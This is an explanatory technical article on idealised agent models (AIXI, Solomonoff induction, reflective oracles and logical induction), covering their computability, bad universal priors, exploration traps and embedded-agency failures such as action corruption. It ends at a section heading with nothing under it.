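# AIXI, reflective oracles and logical induction: infinite-computation models of agents and their use in AI alignment

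## What is an infinite-computation model of an agent?

An infinite-computation model of an agent is a mathematical description of how an ideal reasoner would predict and act with unlimited time and memory. Three such models recur in work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that plans using a weighted average of all programs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that lets programs predict other programs that use the same device. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

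Researchers ignore limits on computing power to find out which problems remain without them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that unlimited computing power would make chess and go trivial, because a program could search the whole game tree, but that predicting the stock market or babysitting a nephew would still seem difficult. A fast machine can't help with those tasks until someone can state what it should compute.

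### A program that meets its own copy

Suppose a program P runs on one machine and an exact copy of P runs on another, with the same inputs. Each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. P has the full source code of both programs. What will the copy do, and what should P do?

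If P predicts the copy by running the copy's code, and the copy predicts P by running P's code, each simulation starts another and neither ever returns an answer. A faster computer would not help, because the chain of simulations never ends. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) raises the same difficulty for Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

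Even if P could predict its copy, it would still be unclear what P should choose. Whatever the copy does, P scores more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But the copy will do exactly what P does, so each scores 3 if P cooperates and 1 if P defects, which favors cooperation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) trace this conflict to two theories of rational choice: causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, and evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action is evidence for. They add that the situation is realistic, since several AI systems may be instances of one base model.

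### Histories, mixtures and bounded loss

The standard setup divides the world into an agent and an environment. On each turn, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. The environment is a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next percept, based on the history and the latest action. The agent's goal is to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. This setup is very general because a percept may depend on everything that has happened so far.

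An agent that does not know its environment needs a list of candidates. That list is its hypothesis class, and each candidate gets a positive prior weight, with weights adding up to at most one. The mixture is the weighted average of all the candidates' predictions. If μᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to a string of data x, and w(i) is its weight, the mixture ξ is

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

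No term in the sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x)

This property is dominance: the mixture gives every string, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that hypothesis i gives it. Now measure a predictor's loss as minus the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to what in fact happened. Taking logarithms of the inequality yields

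loss of ξ ≤ loss of μᵢ + log₂(1/w(i))

A hypothesis with prior weight 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however many observations there are. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives this argument and stresses how little it assumes. The bound holds on every sequence of data, whether or not any hypothesis in the class is true.

Stronger guarantees require the true world to be in the agent's hypothesis class, a condition called realizability. When it holds, the mixture's predictions converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities. Without it, the agent's beliefs can oscillate between hypotheses forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misidentify causes, according to *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research nonprofit behind much of this work. These problems can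 all occur even when prediction loss is low.

Realizability might be false for a single learner in an environment without other agents, but with several learners the assumption can be inconsistent. The multi-agent version, which game theorists call a grain of truth, requires each agent to give positive prior probability to what the others actually do. A learning program P then needs a hypothesis class that contains a world with P in it, but P's behavior depends on which class it uses. If that world is missing from the class, adding it changes P's beliefs and may change P's behavior, so the added hypothesis may no longer describe P correctly.

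### The ladder of computability

Infinite computation comes in degrees, and much of the technical literature consists of working out how much of it a given ideal requires.

Computable quantities are at the lowest level of the hierarchy. A program can output the answer and stop or, for a number with infinitely many digits such as π, compute it to any precision chosen in advance.

At the next level up, a lower semicomputable quantity is one that a program can approximate from below without ever revealing how close it is. *Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) gives an example in which a program runs all numbered programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adds 2⁻ᵉ to a running total whenever program number e halts. The total climbs towards a definite number, but nobody can tell in general how much further it will climb, because a program that has run for a century may halt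 tomorrow, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt.

Solomonoff's prior, the mixture AIXI builds on, is at the same level. It gives a string x the probability that a universal computer, given coin flips as its program, prints something that begins with x. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the two one-bit extensions of x can add up to less than the probability of x. A probability assignment that allows this is called a semimeasure.

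Limit-computable quantities are harder to approximate. A program's guesses converge on the right value, but they may rise or fall on the way, with no known bound on when they settle. The predictions of Solomonoff's prior are an example. The probability that the next bit after a string x is 1 equals the prior of x followed by 1, divided by the prior of x. Approximations to both numbers only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to take the current answer. The answer will be good if the algorithm has run long enough, but the user cannot know whether it has.

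Some problems are harder still, and no program's guesses converge on their answers. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI in its original form is one of these, partly because choosing the best action requires determining whether two actions are exactly tied. They also constructed a nearly optimal variant that is limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses do converge on its choices. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research.

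Sterkenburg doubts that limit-computability provides even this much. Anyone who uses the guesses has to decide when to stop waiting. If a computable rule makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and loses the universal guarantees. If no computable rule makes it, the ideal was never effectively attainable. This objection seems right against treating an ideal predictor as an algorithm one could nearly run. It is weaker against using the hierarchy to measure how uncomputable a model is, which is how most of the results about these models use it.

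### Doing the opposite

No predictor on the lowest rung, however fast or intelligent, can correctly forecast the output of every program that prints 0 or 1. Suppose one could. Then someone could write a program D that runs the predictor on D's own code and prints the opposite of the forecast. The forecast for D would always be wrong, so no such predictor exists. This proof is called the diagonal argument.

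Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, even if it forecasts odds instead of a definite digit. Sterkenburg gives a short version of a proof that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. The proof builds a sequence by computing the predictor's odds for the next bit at each step, then choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor therefore incurs a logarithmic loss of at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, since the predictor is, so some simple program in the class forecasts it perfectly. No computable predictor can therefore dominate all the computable ones, and since the mixture over all computable hypotheses does dominate them, it cannot be computable.

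Giving P more computing power does not remove the problem. A halting oracle is a device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. *The arithmetic hierarchy*, a set of course notes (Hadzilacos, 2025), uses the same do-the-opposite trick to show that a machine with this oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines that also have it. A stronger oracle can, but it fails for machines equipped with the stronger oracle, and so on without end. So P with a halting oracle could predict every ordinary program in its world, but its copy would also have a halting oracle and so would not be an ordinary program.

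The essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the problem with an example that doesn't involve computers. A cartographer wants to draw an accurate map of a road still under construction, but the construction crew will see the map and deliberately build the road differently. Any definite map will be wrong because the map affects the road it describes.

### Agents inside the world

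Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, make the general issue vivid with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei is a dualistic agent, one that stands outside its environment and touches it only through actions and percepts. Emmy is an embedded agent, a part of the world she reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant give four features of agents like her:

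- **No clean input and output channels.** For Alexei the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can ask what each button would do. Emmy's choice is one more fact about her world, and only one choice ever happens. For P, the trouble is that the same computation produces an output in two places.
- **Smaller than the world.** Emmy cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about her surroundings. An exact model of the world would include an exact model of Emmy, with the model inside it.
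- **Able to reason about and change herself.** She can improve her own thinking, but she has to judge whether the improved version will still want what she wants.
- **Made of parts like the rest of the world.** Her parts can change, and a subsystem that she sets to work on a subgoal can end up working against her.

AIXI, like Alexei, is separate from its environment. It can handle environments that a program can compute, but no program can compute AIXI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that AIXI therefore cannot consider itself part of the environment, or consider that the environment might contain other AIXI agents.

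Demski and Garrabrant say the four features are closely connected, but they do not always occur together. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a finite automaton running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. Their agent is always smaller than its world and consists of the same cells. Still, they prove that if the cells bordering the agent's internal state are exactly its input cells, the agent interacts with its surroundings through observations and actions, just as an ordinary learner does. Embedded agents can therefore have clear input and output channels in special cases. These channels do not account for copies of the agent, since the program P inside the border could also be running elsewhere on the grid.

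### Two kinds of not knowing

P has its copy's source code and inputs, so it has no facts about the outside world left to discover, but it is still uncertain about what the copy will do.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program an observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they haven't seen. This uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the computer is instead working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the observer's uncertainty is logical. The answer follows from facts they already have, so they can find it by thinking alone.

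Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, since any statement implies a provable truth. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing any calculation. Bayesian agents are thus logically omniscient, meaning they know every consequence of what they believe. Alexei can be logically omniscient, but P cannot, because the consequence it most needs to know is the result of its own unfinished deliberation.

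The three models remove different limits. AIXI has no limits on time or memory, which makes it more computationally powerful than every environment it can consider. A reflective oracle makes it possible for an agent to predict programs of its own kind, by answering at random in the borderline cases where the diagonal argument would otherwise produce a contradiction. A logical inductor is computable and removes only the limit on practical running time. It does not have to see all the consequences of its beliefs at once.

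## How does AIXI choose its actions?

AIXI combines a predictor with a planner. Ray Solomonoff published the predictor, a mixture of all programs, in 1964. Hutter turned it into an agent by letting the programs respond to actions and adding a search for the plan with the highest expected reward.

### Predicting with every program

Recall that Solomonoff's prior comes from feeding coin flips, as a program, to a universal computer, one that can run any program. A given program p that is ℓ(p) bits long turns up with probability 2^−ℓ(p), because each of its bits has to match a flip. The prior of a string x adds up these probabilities:

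M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Each program in the sum ends at the last bit the computer reads before it finishes printing x, so adding unread bits to a program does not make it count again. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings with short programs get most of the probability. When M predicts the bit after x, only the programs that printed x count.

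*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes deterministic programs, which compute x outright, from samplers. A sampler's first bits describe a statistical model, and it uses the remaining bits as coin flips to draw data from that model. Samplers let M cover worlds that involve chance. Troiani and Murfet prove that M predicts data from a wide range of computable statistical models almost as well as the best-fitting version of the model. For a coin of unknown bias, M's extra loss is at most about half the logarithm of the number of tosses, plus a constant.

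M is also, up to a constant factor, a mixture whose hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Each hypothesis ν has weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. M's predictions converge quickly if the data come from a computable source. Leike and Hutter cite a result that if a predictor that knows the source makes E errors, one that uses M makes at most E plus some multiple of √E.

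### Planning with the mixture

To build an agent, Hutter gives each program the agent's actions as input and reads its output as percepts. Write ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) for the probability that environment ν returns percepts e₁ to eₘ if the agent takes actions a₁ to aₘ. The environment assigns no probability to the actions themselves, and no percept may depend on a later action. The mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), summed over every environment ν

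with weights w(ν) = 2^−K(ν) as before. If m is the last step the agent cares about, then at time t AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The ξ term is the weight of one complete history, made up of the past and one possible future. The square bracket holds the total reward in that future. The sum over eₘ averages over the final percept, and the max before it picks the final action with the best average. Further left, the formula keeps alternating between averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best response, until it reaches the current action, where "argmax" gives the action that attains the maximum. The max for each later action sits inside the sums over earlier percepts, so AIXI plans a response to every percept that might arrive rather than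 a fixed list of actions.

Suppose the agent has two time steps and its hypothesis class contains only two worlds. World 1, with weight 1/2, gives a reward of 1 for action L and 0 for action R. World 2, with weight 1/4, gives a reward of 1 for R and 0 for L. Dividing the weights by their sum, 3/4, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

If it starts with L, there is a 2/3 chance that it gets 1, learns that it is in World 1 and plays L again, for a total of 2. There is a 1/3 chance that it gets 0. That reward removes World 1, so the agent switches to R and gets 1. Starting with L is therefore worth

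2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3

The same reasoning for R gives

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3

so AIXI starts with L. An agent that committed itself to L for both steps would expect only 4/3. The extra 1/3 comes from being able to switch. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring: it values information only as far as the information raises expected reward.

### What the theorems guarantee

If the true environment is in the hypothesis class, AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn converges to the truth with probability one. This guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes, so its estimates for actions it never tries can stay wrong forever.

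AIXI is also optimal on average under its prior. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), summed over every environment ν

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward that π earns in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. No policy scores higher than AIXI. But this is nearly a restatement of AIXI's definition, since Υ is just expected reward in the mixture, which is what AIXI maximizes. It does not mean that AIXI does well in any particular environment.

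*From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI as the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence. Human-level AI and superintelligence are lower on the scale. Human-level AI roughly matches a median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Stronger systems could approach AIXI but never reach it. The paper adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fair to compare it with an architecture and its training method, or to compare a trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialized system may still beat AIXI on a given benchmark, since AIXI is guaranteed to do better only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones.

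An upper bound of this kind depends heavily on the prior, because the same weights define both the agent and the scale.

### Priors that stop the agent from learning

The weights depend on which universal computer runs the programs. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching computers changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant. The number of errors made in predicting a computable sequence also changes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for AIXI.

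A small example shows why acting is different from predicting. An agent can press a button that always gives a reward of 0.5, or it can open a door. In one world the door leads to a reward of 1 forever, and in another it leads to 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. If the agent gives the second world a probability of 0.6, the expected reward per step is 0.4 for the door and 0.5 for the button, so it presses the button. The button gives the same reward in both worlds, so pressing it never changes the probabilities. The agent therefore presses it forever, even if the door would have led to a reward of 1, and all its predictions about its own rewards are correct.

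Leike and Hutter construct a dogmatic prior that can keep AIXI following any computable policy π. They start with an ordinary mixture ξ and build an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the normalized weights are 10/11 and 1/11. These weights don't change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ predict the same percepts. Deviating earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected future reward under ξ is above 0.1. Every environment in the original class still has positive weight, so the new prior counts as universal.

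The policy π can be terrible. Suppose the task is to guess bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. Agents that care only about the next reward are an exception. The threat of later punishment can't deter them, and they do learn to predict the sequence.

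If the agent's lifetime ends at a known step m, a prior can make every policy equally good. Leike and Hutter build such a prior from a computer that reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to reverse some of the agent's actions. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so the agent's choices have no effect on the percepts it should expect.

Legg-Hutter intelligence has the same weakness. An AIXI built with one universal computer can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a scale built with another, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some scale. Pareto optimality, an older criterion that AIXI meets, requires that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this criterion, because wherever two policies act differently, some computable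 environment rewards the first policy's choice and punishes the second's.

Leike and Hutter accept that these computers are unnatural, but nobody has found a good test for naturalness. One proposal requires the chosen computer and a reference computer to imitate each other with short translation programs, but the same problem then arises in choosing the reference computer. The requirement also may not exclude many dogmatic computers. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic computer needs just 4 extra bits to run the reference computer's programs, and the translation in the other direction is short if π is simple. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight universal computers by how easily they imitate one another, but the distribution this method needs does not exist.

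### Is any prior universal?

Sterkenburg argues that even for prediction, Solomonoff's prior is less universal than its advocates suggest. The constant that bounds the difference between two universal computers depends on which two are chosen. For a given sequence, one can make the difference as large as one likes by choosing a suitable second computer. For any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

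Advocates also present the prior as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, because it gives shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg replies that feeding universal computers input from many other random sources, instead of fair coin flips, yields exactly the same family of priors, and then the link between shortness and probability disappears. The predictor succeeds because of dominance, which does not depend on describing the weights as program lengths.

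Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of universal computer and some limit on computation. The claim that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for machine learning to approximate therefore doesn't rule out any computable method of prediction.

These objections don't affect the bound on M's total loss, but they undermine the idea that M is free of bias, or that its bias is the correct one. *From AGI to ASI* partly concedes this, saying that the choice of universal computer may matter in practice and that training on plenty of relevant data may be the remedy. That remedy is reasonable for a predictor, which gets the data whatever it predicts, but weaker for an agent, because a bad prior can stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct the prior.

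### Traps and exploration

More exploration would help the agent with the button, but the door could lead to a trap, a part of the environment with low rewards that the agent can never leave. If one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and another to 0 forever, and a second possible world swaps them, no policy does well in both worlds, because the agent can only learn which world it is in by going through a door, and then it can't go back.

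Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards. One is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach that of the best policy available from its current position. An agent in a trap can easily meet this standard, since no policy could do better from there. AIXI does not meet it in every computable environment, because it may stop exploring too early.

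Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent and achieves a weak form of asymptotic optimality, in which the average shortfall goes to zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable agent with the same property. Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good goal, because BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

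*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The agent's value converges to the optimal value. Leike also showed that the total reward the agent loses to mistakes grows more slowly than time, but had to assume that the agent can recover from them.

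Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe AIQI, a newer agent that does not model its environment. It uses a mixture of predictors to predict the total discounted reward that will follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability, it acts at random instead. They prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the optimum. AIXI cannot do this across all computable environments for ε below 1/4, because no deterministic policy can.

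So long-run optimality requires neither an explicit world model nor planning. But AIQI's proof needs a grain-of-truth condition that AIXI avoids. The rewards AIQI predicts depend on its own future behavior, so its hypothesis class must contain a correct predictor of the results of that behavior. Kim and Lee use reflective oracles to satisfy this condition. AIQI can also fail when it has to learn from a history that another policy produced, while AIXI succeeds in that setting whenever any policy can.

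AIQI also never stops taking random actions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof allows at most one random action in a thousand. If a trap is always one action away, even that rate will eventually lead AIQI into it. The theorem still holds afterwards, because it compares AIQI's performance only with what is still possible.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

Published statements about AIXI's computability appear to conflict, but most of the conflict disappears once one specifies which version of AIXI is meant and whether near-optimal actions are good enough. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI's actions limit-computable, while Leike and Hutter say that AIXI is not limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says only that AIXI "may be as hard as" a level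 called Δ₃.

In the table, Δ₃ means limit-computable by a machine with a halting oracle, and Δ₄ means the same with the next stronger oracle. The AIXI rows are for an infinite future with discounted rewards.

| What one wants to compute | Level that suffices | Known lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior of a string | Lower semicomputable | Not computable |
| Its prediction of the next bit | Limit-computable | Not lower semicomputable |
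| AIXI, original definition, exact | Δ₄ | Not limit-computable for some universal computers |
| AIXI, original definition, within ε | Δ₃ | Not limit-computable for some universal computers and some ε |
| AIXI, recursive definition, exact | Δ₃ | Not computable; may or may not be limit-computable |
| AIXI, recursive definition, within ε | Limit-computable | Not computable for some universal computers and some ε |

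Sterkenburg gives a short proof for the second row. If the predictions were lower semicomputable, a program could print 1s until the approximation showed that the predictor gave another 1 a probability above one half, then print a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would keep giving the 0s a probability below one half. This contradicts the fact that Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence.

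The original and recursive definitions of AIXI differ only when an environment might stop producing percepts, which a semimeasure allows. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end, so AIXI chooses the second action. It chooses the first under the recursive definition, which counts every reward the agent receives. The recursive definition is also easier to compute because rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only raise the total. Under the original definition, looking further ahead can also lower the estimate.

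An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best doesn't need to detect exact ties. It can estimate each action's value closely and take the action with the largest estimate. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that some versions of the value are lower semicomputable, a stronger property than limit-computability, but adds that this does not directly improve the result for near-optimal actions. Practical programs have to restrict AIXI further, for example by using a smaller hypothesis class.

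No choice of universal computer makes exact AIXI computable. Leike and Hutter prove this with a diagonal argument. If AIXI were computable, its hypothesis class would include an environment that runs AIXI's own program, gives reward 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives reward 1 forever after the first deviation. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But every percept would match this environment, so its weight would never fall below its starting weight w, and the expected value of deviating would always be at least w. AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

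## Where does AIXI fail for an agent that is part of its world?

Critics of AIXI often treat three separate failures as one. AIXI cannot represent a world that contains another agent like itself. It plans as if it will always carry out the actions it chooses. It also doesn't account for the time and computation that its own thinking uses. These failures have different causes, so fixing one does not necessarily fix the others.

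### A world with a second AIXI in it

No program can compute AIXI, so a world where the agent observes a second AIXI's moves is outside AIXI's hypothesis class, and the learning problem is not realizable. The agent will still predict the second AIXI almost as well as the best hypothesis in the class, but its predictions may not converge to the truth.

Giving the agent less computing power does not help. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a predictor that considers only programs shorter than some length, running for at most t steps per turn. Simulating them all takes the predictor more than t steps per turn. Simulating any world that contains the predictor therefore also takes more than t steps, so the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence. For unbounded agents, reflective oracles can remove this mismatch by putting the agent and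 its hypotheses at the same level of computability.

### Actions that go wrong

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau thinks the common worry that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head, because it does not believe that anything in the world can hurt it, goes too far. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he points out that a dualistic agent can treat its sensors and limbs as part of the environment. It can then predict that a falling anvil will destroy them and end its rewards. The standard setup is fairly safe as long as the agent's brain is unbreakable, does not age and is immune to drugs and heat. Without those conditions, the agent may compute its actions differently from how it expects to.

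Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example due to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its hardware, making it do things it did not decide to do. Wyeth calls this action corruption.

AIXI would not learn to stay out of the hot room. Suppose cleaning a corridor earns 0.6 per step. In the hot room, the action "clean" earns 1 and the action "stop" earns 0, but radiation turns half of the robot's "clean" commands into "stop". Going in is then worth 0.5 per step on average, so the robot should stay in the corridor. AIXI's history contains many steps in the hot room where it stopped and got 0, and others where it cleaned and got 1, so it correctly learns what each action earns. But when it plans, the max in its formula picks the better action at every future step. It therefore plans to clean every time, values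 the hot room at 1 per step, and keeps going back in.

The mistake is in the planning formula, which takes no account of which action will actually occur. AIXI's model of the room is already right, so more data won't fix this.

Wyeth and Hutter devised a patch that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At each step, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen at every earlier point and replaces the corrupted actions in its history with those intended ones. It then treats the radiation as an ordinary feature of the room. The robot sees that "clean" earns 1 about half the time, values the room at 0.5 and stays in the corridor. The patch covers corrupted actions, but the world can also alter an agent's memory. Orseau says an agent would generally find it difficult to notice such changes.

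### Thinking that costs something

In Soares's Heating Up game, the heat from an agent's computation can affect its reward. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do it means reversing a hash, which takes a huge amount of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys its prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. An agent that stays cool gets 1 for P and 10 for X, while one that overheats gets 0 for either.

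No environment in the standard setup can express this game, because an environment responds only to an agent's actions, not to how the agent arrived at them. Suppose two machines both choose P, but one answers at once and the other first spends an hour on the hash. They follow the same policy, yet the game gives the first machine 1 and the second 0. Soares concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is not well defined for such cases. Even judging how well an agent could have done would require knowing whether its hardware could find X without getting too hot.

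Wyeth thinks the example is not very good. Nobody will ever run AIXI itself, only approximations of it. If an approximation controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn from experience how those computations affect the world, including that they set off thermometers. If it has no such control, the game is unfair, though after similar experiences it could predict that it will heat up. Which case applies depends on where one draws the boundary around the approximation.

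In Wyeth's improved version of the game, heat from the agent's thinking damages its hardware, so it takes actions it did not intend. AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its decisions instead of predicting them. But the game is then another case of action corruption, in which thinking causes the corruption.

The objection seems right about what an approximation would learn, but it doesn't show how the theory of AIXI could explain when to stop thinking. Exact AIXI weighs every program before every action and cannot choose to weigh fewer. Wyeth accepts this and no longer believes the theory of AIXI can directly address bounded reasoning. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so its theory does not explain when to use one.

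### Predicting actions and percepts together

If AIXI fails because it treats its own actions as coming from outside the world, an obvious repair is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including actions. Wyeth recalls once believing that this was a brilliant solution. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

Unlike an environment, a joint model has no real outside input, according to *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026). It describes the single process that agent and environment produce together. To use the model to choose an action, the agent has to ask what would follow if it saw itself take each one. Each action then counts as evidence, which shifts weight toward the hypotheses that assigned it higher probability.

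Suppose that, for the program P and its copy from the start, two hypotheses have equal weight. In world A the copy cooperates and P cooperates with probability 0.9. In world B the copy defects and P cooperates with probability 0.1. If P considers cooperating, the weight of A rises to 0.9, which gives an expected score of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. If P considers defecting, the weight of A falls to 0.1, which gives an expected score of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Joint AIXI would therefore cooperate. An agent that, like AIXI, keeps both weights at 1/2 whatever it does would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

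After this repair, Solomonoff's guarantee may no longer apply. It requires a computable source for the entire sequence, and half of the sequence now consists of joint AIXI's own actions, which no program in the mixture is known to generate. The percepts may still follow a simple rule given the actions. Can the predictor learn that rule if no program in the mixture generates the actions?

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, had answered this question for plain prediction, where it had been open for six years. They considered sequences in which each even bit copies the odd bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. The pattern makes the even bits easy to predict, but on some of these sequences the probability that Solomonoff's prior M assigns to the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

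The proof builds strings after which M assigns almost no probability to either next bit. For a given n, the construction starts from the empty string and runs the approximations to M. Whenever one of the two possible next bits turns out to give a string with probability above 2^−n, it appends the other bit. Each step rules out at least 2^−n of probability, so the string stops growing after at most 2^n steps. Neither one-bit continuation of the final string, z, has probability above 2^−n. But M(z) is at least about 1/n², up to a constant factor, because a short program can build z from n alone. For n = 20 and ignoring the constant, z has probability 1/400, while its two continuations together have at most about 1/500,000. Nearly all the weight on z belongs to programs that print z and then output nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues chain such strings together, with a larger share of the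 probability lost each time, and then write every bit twice to create the copying pattern.

M's probability for the correct bit always stays above some fixed positive number, and the ratio of the wrong bit's probability to the correct bit's tends to zero. M assigns the remaining probability to the sequence ending, although the sequence never ends.

Wyeth and Hutter extend this to a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice back as the reward. They prove that for some action sequences, the probability the joint mixture assigns to every reward matching the action falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. AIXI's own mixture includes this environment as a hypothesis, so the probability it assigns never falls below a fixed positive value. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's.

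Normalizing restores some of what is lost. This means dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum at each step, so that they add up to 1. The normalized predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, on any action sequence for which percepts keep arriving. Its predictions are no harder to compute, since both versions are limit-computable. But nobody has a bound on how fast it learns. It is an open problem whether it also learns environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think that is unlikely.

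In both theorems, an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this worst case because they know of no useful guarantee about predicting joint AIXI's real actions. The sequences that defeat the predictor cannot be computable, and the agent itself may never produce one. In the echo environment, for example, the best policy is to choose 1 forever, and M easily learns to predict an endless string of 1s. Their result shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, but it does not prove that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

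Even if it learns well, joint AIXI in this form still assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step, so it would keep walking into the radiation. To avoid this, an agent must also predict its own later actions.

### Does lost probability mean death?

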